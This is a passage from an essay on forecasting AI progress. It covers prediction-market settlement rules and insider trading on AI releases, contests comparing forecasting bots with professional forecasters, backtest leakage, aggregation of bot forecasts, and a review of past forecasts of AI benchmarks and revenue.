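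Kalshi also may not list the winning model. In July, September and October 2026, none of its listed models came first, so everyone who still held a Yes share lost. The prices of the listed Claude models therefore don't add up to Anthropic's chance of winning.

The two exchanges also check the leaderboard at different times, Kalshi at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket at noon, so they could name different winners if the leader changes in between. Kalshi's contract terms, *TOPMODEL*, rank models by a measure that allows ties for first place when the votes don't clearly separate the models. Ties go to the model with the higher score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. Polymarket's last tie-breaker is the alphabetical order of the companies' names. Both exchanges use the version of the leaderboard without "style control", an adjustment for features such as the length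 and formatting of answers, so a trader who looks at another version may see a different leader. Kalshi ignores later revisions to the leaderboard, which settles the contract quickly but means the result stands even if it came from a temporary error.

Markets on valuations can be just as sensitive to their rules. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the shares rose 17% on their first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. That implies a value of about $1.50 trillion at the offer price. Both figures fall on boundaries between Polymarket's ranges, so the winning range could depend on which price the rules used and how many shares they counted.

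The best-documented settlement disputes are not about AI, but similar procedures would apply to an AI market. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* describes a $16 million market on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files in 2025. On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer and others have two hours to challenge it, with each side typically posting a bond of about $750. Holders of a digital token called UMA then vote, and those with more tokens have more votes. The market resolved Yes although the government had released no documents.

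Voters can hold positions in the contracts they vote on. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports that one prominent participant did this regularly and defended it by saying that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Traders have a reason to learn the details of a case, but those with large positions also have a reason to vote for the answer that pays them.

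Kalshi decides disputes itself. In one case it paid No holders 74 cents a share and Yes holders 26 cents. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* recounts that a trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges in the US, and sought about $3,700. The CFTC distanced itself from the dispute and stressed that the exchanges govern themselves.

### The market on AI 2027

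On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually settles it. One market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, had 60 traders and covered five claims from or based on the scenario. One claim was that a company would release a model trained with 10²⁷ arithmetic operations by the end of 2025. It was still trading at 28% in February 2026.

By then the deadline had passed, so the price reflected traders' doubts about what had already happened and their guesses about how the creator would rule, rather than a forecast of AI progress. Companies often don't publish how much computing they used, and the creator had asked traders for evidence on both sides as 2025 ended. A reader who saw only "28%" might have thought the event could still happen.

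Other claims changed meaning while people were trading. A trader asked whether $45 billion in "2026 annual revenue" meant the year's total or the annualised rate at the end of the year. In October 2025 the creator chose the total, after consulting three chatbots. If a company's annualised revenue rose steadily from $20 billion to $60 billion during the year, its total would be about $40 billion, so it would reach $45 billion only by the year-end rate.

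The creator's later comments changed the claim that AI could "do everything taught by a CS degree" to a claim that experts agree AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. An AI might know the whole syllabus and still be unable to do the job, so readers need those comments to interpret the stored prices of 70% for revenue and 48% for the degree.

### Trading on inside knowledge

Employees of AI companies know release dates and test results before the public. In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December, and GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th. In *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, Drew calculated from the accounts' public records that four of them made over $13,000 in total. The timing is suspicious, but a correct bet on a widely expected release doesn't prove that the traders had inside information.

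In early 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. The report also mentions 77 suspicious positions held in 60 digital wallets, though one person can control several wallets.

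The largest known case involves an employee of an AI company, but his bets concerned Google's search data, not an AI release. In May 2026, US authorities arrested Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accuses him of using confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. Prosecutors charged him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the CFTC brought a parallel case.

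Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) explains that the commodities charge treats the bets as swaps, a kind of financial contract, and alleges that the defendant breached a duty to his employer. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. The court's decision could affect whether prosecutors can use the same law against someone who bets on a model release.

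Exchanges have also punished insiders. Kalshi fined an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 over trades related to a video stream (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*). Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The AlphaRaccoon case partly supports this, since online communities had guessed that the trader worked at Google. But the criminal complaint alleges that the username then disappeared from the account, and a more careful insider could spread smaller bets over many accounts.

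Some people think prediction markets should welcome insiders. If a release looks 40% likely and an employee who knows the date buys until the price reaches 90 cents, everyone who reads the price is better informed. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets add a "signal".

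One reply is that insider trading is a form of theft, an argument Dubach takes from the financial columnist Matt Levine in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*. Traders are supposed to look for information that others lack, but an employee's knowledge of a release date belongs to the employer. On this view, insider trading is wrong even if it makes the price more accurate.

Insiders can also reduce accuracy by driving other traders away. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 60% chance and offers Yes shares at 62 cents. If one buyer in ten is an insider who knows that the event will happen, the seller gains an average of 2 cents from each of the other nine and loses 38 cents to the insider. That is an average loss of 2 cents a share, so the seller has to charge at least 64 cents to break even. As the share of insiders grows, the gap between bids and offers widens and fewer people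 trade.

The extra accuracy is also of limited use for forecasting AI progress. An employee may know what the company will release next week, but nobody has inside knowledge of what AI will be able to do in five years. A price jump a few days before an announcement lets people learn the news slightly earlier, but it doesn't improve longer-term forecasts.

### Markets compared with polls

The Good Judgment Project ran the main direct test of markets against polls of forecasters, and its researchers, led by Pavel Atanasov, published the results in 2017. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, on 261 geopolitical events over two years. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of those probabilities. But the teams' forecasts were more accurate than market prices once the researchers gave more weight to recent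 forecasts and to people with better records, then recalibrated the result. Polls had the largest advantage early in long-running questions.

The study covered no questions about AI progress, and its traders competed for rank instead of betting their own money. Superforecasters did better than market prices on ForecastBench, but they had seen an earlier price before they answered, so that isn't a clean test either. Neither result shows whether markets or polls are better at forecasting AI.

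One unresolved AI question allows a comparison between market prices and a panel's forecasts. Kalshi lists nine contracts on which company will lead the coding section of the benchmark LiveBench on 31 December 2026. In August, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported that Anthropic's contract was trading near 60 cents, while a panel of eight gave Anthropic a median chance of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a contract would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing.

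If the panel is right, a No share on Anthropic bought for about 40 cents has a 65% chance of paying $1, an average gain of 25 cents. Four months of interest at 4% a year is too small to explain that gap. Either the traders or the panel misjudged the race, or too few people were trading to correct the price. The result on 31 December will support one forecast over the other, but a single question is weak evidence of whether traders or the panel forecast better in general.

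## Admitting AI systems as forecasters

Some traders in these markets are programs. Tournament organisers must decide whether to admit programs and whether to count their answers in the crowd's forecast. Both decisions depend largely on how well the programs forecast, and the best evidence comes from contests in which they answer the same questions as skilled people.

### How a forecasting bot works

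Most forecasting bots combine a language model, which does the reasoning, with a "scaffold", code that controls what the model reads and when it answers. Metaculus runs some of the simplest itself. Its program downloads a question with its background and resolution criteria, gets summaries of recent articles from a news search service, and puts everything into a prompt, which Metaculus has published. The prompt tells the model that it is a professional forecaster at a job interview. Before giving a probability on the last line, the model has to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the question could resolve No, and one way it could resolve Yes.

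The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the program collects five drafts and combines them into the forecast it submits.

More elaborate bots do more research. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 bot contest, runs several searches at once and takes screenshots of the web pages named in the resolution criteria so a model can read them. A system from the company Cassi AI breaks each question into smaller ones and discards irrelevant or outdated articles. Several models then forecast, and another model reviews their reasoning before producing the final number. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that its bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another.

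Astral Codex Ten describes a trial of a bot from the company FutureSearch. The bot estimated a 7% chance that respiratory infections such as colds would halve in the United States by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Preseen's bot estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but the two bots may have used the same sources, and nobody can check the answer until 2040.

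The choice of language model made the most difference in the early bot contests. A simple Metaculus bot came first in one contest in early 2025. By autumn 2025 most entrants used leading models, and scaffolds began to matter more. According to a Metaculus review, the five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question, a gain equal to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In spring 2026, none of Metaculus's simple bots reached the top ten.

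It is less clear which parts of a scaffold help. Among the autumn winners, bots that limited how extreme their forecasts could be tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.48, but in spring the correlation was −0.03. Metaculus's spring survey tested 33 features on about 40 bots. Four had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would appear less than 5% of the time if the feature made no difference. With 33 tests, chance alone would produce one or two such results, and none of the four remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Avoiding bugs does help. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because it confused two units, and others gave near-certain forecasts because they treated an open question as already resolved.

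### Bots against professionals in FutureEval

Metaculus runs a programme of bot contests called FutureEval, with a $50,000 contest every four months and a $1,000 contest every two weeks (Metaculus, *FutureEval*). The first season opened in July 2024 with more than 300 yes-or-no questions. Each stayed open for 24 hours, and only a bot's last forecast counted (Metaculus 2024). Wilson and Bash report that 34 bot makers competed for $30,000 on 424 questions in early 2025. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by 15 March.

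Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their records on the site, answer some of the same questions as the bots, including 99 in spring. Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. It combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and the best bots' forecasts into another, and calculates the head-to-head score. A negative score means the professionals did better.

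| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The confidence interval is the range of average scores, over many more questions of the same kind, that would be compatible with the results. The summer interval is an estimate based on the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.

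Metaculus changed the contest in 2025, which may partly explain the bots' apparent decline early that year. The 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions. In 2025 Metaculus added other types, on which it notes that the professionals' lead tends to be larger. The bot "team" also varied. In the last quarter of 2024 it was a single bot because, Metaculus reports, adding others did not help under the selection method then in use.

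The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large for these explanations to account for. A score of −20 means giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less.

The professionals finished ahead in both 2026 seasons, but by so little that luck could explain it. The change between seasons, from −1.25 to −0.26, could also easily be chance. The results do not prove that the teams are equal either, because the spring interval includes a professional lead of nearly 5 points and a bot lead of more than 2. To show equality, an organiser would have to decide in advance how small a gap counts as equal, then ask enough questions to rule out anything larger. If the limit were one point and scores varied as much as in spring, this would take about 1,300 shared questions, 13 times as many as Metaculus had.

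The professionals beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bot team scored −2.5 on 63 yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on nine multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on 21 questions about quantities. In mid-2025 it had scored −14.8, −32.9 and −23.2 on the same types. Metaculus warns against relying on these breakdowns by question type because the samples are small.

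In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, but the two teams were almost level, so combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than it helped the professionals. By summer, only four of the ten beat every bot.

### ForecastBench and the frozen human score

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench lets outside developers submit systems that use search tools, extra training or several models. In July 2026 the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large in the same direction would appear about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

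In May, AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions, such as those about share prices. In July, Cassi's AI ranked above them on market questions, which come from prediction platforms. The institute considered the second result more significant because market questions often require judgement about events with no close precedent. It also said in its announcement that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

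Good Judgment replied a week later in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the human forecasts dated from July 2024, when the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts, while the AI systems had two more years to improve. The institute had listed the age of the human forecasts among its own caveats.

The comparison is also biased in the other direction. A reader of Bastani and colleagues pointed out that it compares one model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, so only the humans benefit from aggregation. A fairer test would compare teams with teams, as FutureEval does, and let both sides update their forecasts.

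Good Judgment also doubted that the market questions tested judgement. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The answers to both come from databases, and a program can easily analyse the past figures.

The most serious objection is that AI systems may copy the market prices they are shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own test models with and without the price. Their median score on the Brier Index was 51.5 without it, little better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price.

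Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median beat the market price by 5.7 and 4.7 points, respectively. Neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 comparisons. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and one wrote that 36% seemed "about right". The evidence that either has skill beyond the market's is therefore weak.

Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but, according to its own explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one correct forecast of a likely event is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Good Judgment also mentioned that Metaculus's professionals had led the bots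 "by a large margin". That was true of the results Metaculus had published by then, but the spring results came out in September.

By early December, no results had appeared from the institute's planned autumn round with superforecasters, so the claim of parity still depends on the 2024 forecasts.

### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on the same leaderboard. Each season has roughly fifty questions on current events, such as who will win an election in Nepal. *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* (Booth, 2025) reported that a bot from the company Mantic had come eighth in the summer 2025 Cup. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and Preseen's bot came third.

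In July, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621. Bots held five of the top ten places. Metaculus says the autumn Cup has a $5,000 prize pool and runs until 1 January 2027.

A forecaster's rank in one Cup is weak evidence of skill. Only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. A Preseen bot that had done well in spring was around 40th. Astral Codex Ten concluded in July that the best bots and the best people were too close to rank, with bots perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere. Preseen's bot had recently won Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions.

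Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people who work in teams with simple tools. It argues that much of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, which a more intelligent forecaster could not remove. The results so far fit this view, but they also fit a steady improvement in AI forecasting that is only now passing the human level. Clear wins by the bots over the next few seasons would be strong evidence against the prediction.

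### Tests on past questions

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so developers often test a bot on questions that have already resolved. This risks leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the bot. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or a search may return an article that was updated later but still carries its original date. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcomes.

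Several claims that AI had matched top forecasters came from such tests. In one, a model scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower scores are better). However, the researchers had recalibrated only the model's forecasts. Without recalibration, the model scored 0.0999. An informal check on other questions also did not reproduce the model's success.

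A better-designed test evaluated the AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, on two past rounds of ForecastBench. The system's Brier score was 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers estimated that 1.65% of the search results contained leaked information. At that rate, if a bot reads 30 results per question and the leaks are spread at random, about 39% of questions will have at least one leak. Most leaks may not reveal the answer, but if they improved the Brier score from 0.2 to 0 on three questions in 200, the average would fall by 0.003, which is as large as the system's lead over the superforecasters.

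Developers can reduce the risk of leakage by using a model whose training ended before the questions opened, and by searching only an archive they saved at the time. Even then, an organiser should treat the result only as a reason to admit the bot to a live contest, where this kind of leakage is impossible.

When developers have no outcomes to tune a bot against, they sometimes tune it to match the crowd's forecast. Metaculus tried this with a prompt for GPT-4.1. The new prompt brought the bot closer to the crowd on the test questions, but in the autumn 2025 contest it earned 2.8 points per question, compared with 4.7 for the original prompt.

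### Ranking bots with people

A joint leaderboard makes it easy to compare bots with people, but a ranking by total score favours whoever answers the most questions, which is easier for bots. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd out of about 1,130, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and 33rd place among those 54 would be below the middle. An organiser who uses a joint leaderboard should therefore also publish a ranking of entrants who answered nearly everything.

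Developers can also enter several versions of the same bot, and one may finish near the top by luck. Two Preseen bots were in the top five of the spring bot contest. The organiser can ask each developer to name one main entry before the season begins. It can also give bots and people separate prizes so that professional developers don't drive out amateurs.

Many top human forecasters already use AI for research. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. Organisers of contests between people and bots should therefore ask participants how they used AI, because otherwise they may be comparing bots with people who had AI help.

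### Adding bots to the crowd's forecast

Bots can improve a crowd's forecast if they make different mistakes from the people in it. In the AIA Forecaster's tests on busy prediction markets, the market was more accurate than the AI, but according to *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone.

The benefit disappears if the bots are nearly identical. Suppose ten people's forecasts are spread evenly from 10% to 55%, with a median of 32.5%. Adding one bot that forecasts 70% raises the median to 35%. With eleven copies of the bot, the median is 70%, even though the extra copies add no evidence. Bots with different names can cause the same problem if they use the same model and the same news search. An organiser can combine the forecasts from each group of similar bots into one before adding it to the crowd.

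Bots that read the crowd's forecast create another kind of duplication. If the crowd says 40%, a bot copies it, and the organiser counts the copy as an independent opinion, the aggregate looks better supported than it is. The organiser can hide the crowd's forecast until the bots have answered, but bots may still find prices for similar questions elsewhere.

The simplest solution is to publish human and bot forecasts separately. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three companies' bots side by side, with the bots' explanations. Readers can then see when people and bots disagree, and an organiser can later use the resolved questions to work out how much weight to give the bots.

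### Questions about AI, conditions and the distant future

Success at forecasting current events may not carry over to questions about AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's advances every year. One of Alexander's examples is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. FutureEval includes questions about AI, but Metaculus published the spring results by question type, not by subject.

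The instructions developers give their bots may contribute to the problem. Metaculus's prompt includes the reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most elections and wars, but it could make forecasts of benchmark scores too low. Metaculus could test this by removing the reminder from the prompts of half its bots and comparing the two groups' scores on AI questions.

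The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully grasp the concept. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute is preparing a new test.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show a policymaker what effect a policy would have. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident next year. A safety law has an 80% chance of passing if the accident happens and a 10% chance otherwise. The chance of an accident in the second year is 30% if there was one in the first year and 5% if there was not, whether or not the law passes. The correct forecast of an accident in the second year is then 22% if the law passes and 6% if it doesn't. A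 careless reader would conclude that the law causes accidents, but the forecasts differ only because both the law and a second accident are more likely after a first accident.

The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI can estimate causes. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see directly what the decision caused. The experiment may show how much less accurate a system is on causal questions than on ordinary ones, although the real world is harder to predict than a game.

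There is almost no evidence of how well the bots forecast over long horizons, because the contests that established their skill mostly ask about the next few months. Astral Codex Ten reports that FutureSearch's bot gave a 1% chance, and Preseen's 2.2%, to a US-China treaty that would slow AI and use cryptography to verify data centres' activity. Alexander, who hopes for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the range in which the bots are reliable, and admitted that this was awkward for someone who wants others to trust the bots.

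Bots could help with distant questions indirectly, by forecasting hundreds of short-term indicators for a few dollars each. But interpreting an indicator requires conditional forecasts, and the AI systems did worse on those in the institute's test.

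## Judging a record of forecasts on AI

Before relying on a bot, a panel or a single writer, a reader should check how their earlier forecasts turned out. This check is more reliable when the reviewer includes every forecast they made and decides how each question will be settled before looking up the answers. The reviewer then compares forecasters on the same questions, includes some simple forecasting rules in the comparison, and checks whether the winner's lead could be luck. Many reviews instead draw conclusions from a few striking successes or failures.

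### Collecting and settling the forecasts

Suppose twenty commentators each make five predictions that have even odds of coming true. The chance that at least one gets all five right is 47%. That person's record looks impressive alone, but not to someone who has seen all 100 predictions. A reviewer of one person's forecasts has the same problem, because people tend to repeat the ones that came true. It helps to take the wording and date of each forecast from a copy the forecaster can't edit, such as a web archive.

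Whether forecasters seem to have overestimated or underestimated AI can depend on which forecasts are judged. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates notable public predictions about 2025 and finds that most overestimated AI. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and none did. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the best score was 37.2%. The article describes its collection as a convenience sample and notes that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress. LEAP's organisers asked everyone on their panel the same questions, and many of the forecasts they collected in 2025 were too low.

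Reviewers should also write the rules for settling forecasts before they know the outcomes. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false "in the relevant sense" and rejects lines of code as a measure. That may be right, but a reviewer who chooses the measure afterwards can't be sure that the result didn't influence the choice. One person could write the rules without knowing the results, and another could look up the results without knowing who made each forecast.

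Forecasters should be compared only on questions they all answered at about the same time, because someone who answers in December has evidence that wasn't available in June.

### Simple rules as competitors

A score means little unless the reviewer knows how well someone could have done without any judgement. Forecasts of quantities are usually compared with the no-change rule and the trend rule, which together were hard for individuals to beat in the 2022 tournament. Forecasts of events can be compared with the base rate, the share of similar cases in which the event happened. If forecasting the base rate gives an average Brier score of 0.20 and a forecaster scores 0.15, the forecaster's error is a quarter lower.

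"The trend continues" can mean several things. The record score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24% in December 2024 and was 40.7% a year later. The table shows four ways to extend that trend for another year.

| Starting score | Same gain in percentage points | Same gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 96% |
| 24% | 57% | 60% |

By September 2026 the score was 94%, so the trend rule did very well or failed badly, depending on the version. Todd attributes some of his errors to thinking in percentage points, which makes a rise from 2% to 4% look the same as one from 10% to 12%. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Log odds treat low scores in nearly the same way and also prevent a forecast from passing 100%. A reviewer should choose a version of the rule in advance or publish the results for all of them.

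To compare a rule with people who gave distributions, the reviewer has to give the rule a distribution too. If the trend rule has typically missed by 10 points, its forecast can be a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over n independent questions, luck typically moves the average difference by 0.15/√n, which is called the standard error. If the two were equally skilled, the average would be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time. A lead of 0.02 reaches that threshold when

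n = (1.96 × 0.15/0.02)² ≈ 216.

An organiser planning a contest needs more than 216 questions. If the true advantage is 0.02, the measured lead will fall below 0.02 about half the time, and a contest of that size would then fail to detect the advantage. About 441 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Smaller leads require far more questions. The AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters was 0.003, and if its scores varied by the same amount, ruling out luck would take about 9,600 questions.

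These numbers assume independent questions. If the score differences on n questions have an average correlation of r, the questions carry as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With an average correlation of 0.1, 50 AI questions are worth 50/5.9, or about 8. A lead would then have to be about 0.10 to pass the threshold, compared with 0.04 if the questions were independent. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because at this correlation even a thousand are worth fewer than ten. Adding years helps more. If each year had 50 questions and the years were unrelated, four years would be worth about 34 independent questions.

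Score differences are correlated across questions when one forecaster is consistently more optimistic about AI than the other, since a single year of fast progress then gives the optimist the better score on nearly every question. Shared data can have a similar effect. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), which began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence, found that repeated observations depended heavily on a few sources and that some benchmarks had changed their scale or testing methods between versions. One tester's mistake can therefore affect the answers to many questions.

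A reviewer who doesn't know the correlation can sort the questions into groups that probably share a cause, such as the same model release, and count which forecaster did better in each group. If one forecaster wins seven of eight groups, the evidence is still not conclusive, because two equally skilled forecasters would produce a result at least that lopsided about 7% of the time.

### Todd's review of eighteen months

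In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He had joined LEAP in August 2025 and made forecasts there that he calls formal but rushed. The table shows the main items.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
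| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task completed with 80% reliability (METR) | Most people: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most people: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
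| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem | Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |

Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For three of Todd's own formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his range, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. The main exception was the wider economy, where most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this time.

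Todd's explanation is that AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. METR's measure shows how much the assumed trend matters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 3.4 hours for LEAP's experts, which implies a doubling about every seven months from the record of 1.5 hours in April 2026. Todd's 6 hours implies a doubling about every four months.

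Todd had taken part in the contest he was reviewing, and he chose which items to discuss. He was open about his misses, but a different selection could have given a different impression. The AI 2027 scenario appears too cautious in the table because Anthropic's revenue was so high, although the scenario's authors estimate that events overall have moved at only 70% to 90% of the pace it described. Most of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, so in October, as in LEAP's early results, only underestimates could be identified. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may prove too high.

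The outcomes need checking too. For LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), the Forecasting Research Institute had recorded 33% in December 2025, not 53%. Todd's forecast of 23% was too low either way, but whether it missed by 10 or 30 percentage points depends on the source.

The favourable verdict on company leaders has the weakest support, because they did not answer the panel's questions. Todd compares their public statements with events and suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. A rule that allows a prediction three times as long as promised is easy to satisfy, especially when someone devises it after the events. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. The same rule would give that prediction until 2027.

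Nearly all the underestimates in Todd's review could have the same cause, the acceleration that began in 2024. They are good evidence that forecasters were too cautious about AI's capabilities and revenue in this period. But they are much weaker evidence that experts generally forecast AI better than superforecasters, because a group that was slightly more optimistic about everything would have done better on almost every item.

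### The 2024 survey of AI researchers

The largest error in Todd's review comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that OpenAI's AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, and that the company made the result public on 8 September 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) dates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to 20 November. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof using the company's internal Claude models.

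The research group AI Impacts runs this survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition, in which the estimate for the same kind of problem was 27 years, or 2050. That is four years later than the date in the earlier edition. The change may be noise, since only about 250 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 answered each question about a task.

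Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A task can therefore be feasible before anyone has done it, which makes the miss slightly worse.

To calculate the date, the researchers asked each person for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a curve to them, averaged everyone's curves and found the year when the average reached 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The form of the question also has a large effect. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years for machines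 that outperform people at every task, and the second group's implied 34. But even halving the 30-year wait for the mathematics problem would give a date of about 2040.

A median of 2054 leaves some chance of a much earlier date. If the chance were the same every year, a 30-year median would mean about a 4% chance by September 2026. A 4% event is a serious surprise, but the 2023 edition covered 39 tasks, and a reviewer who looks for the worst forecast in a list that long will usually find a bad one. A fairer test would cover the whole list. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* did this for the 2016 edition, in which 352 researchers forecast 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. This assessment came after the release of ChatGPT but well before the recent results in mathematics.

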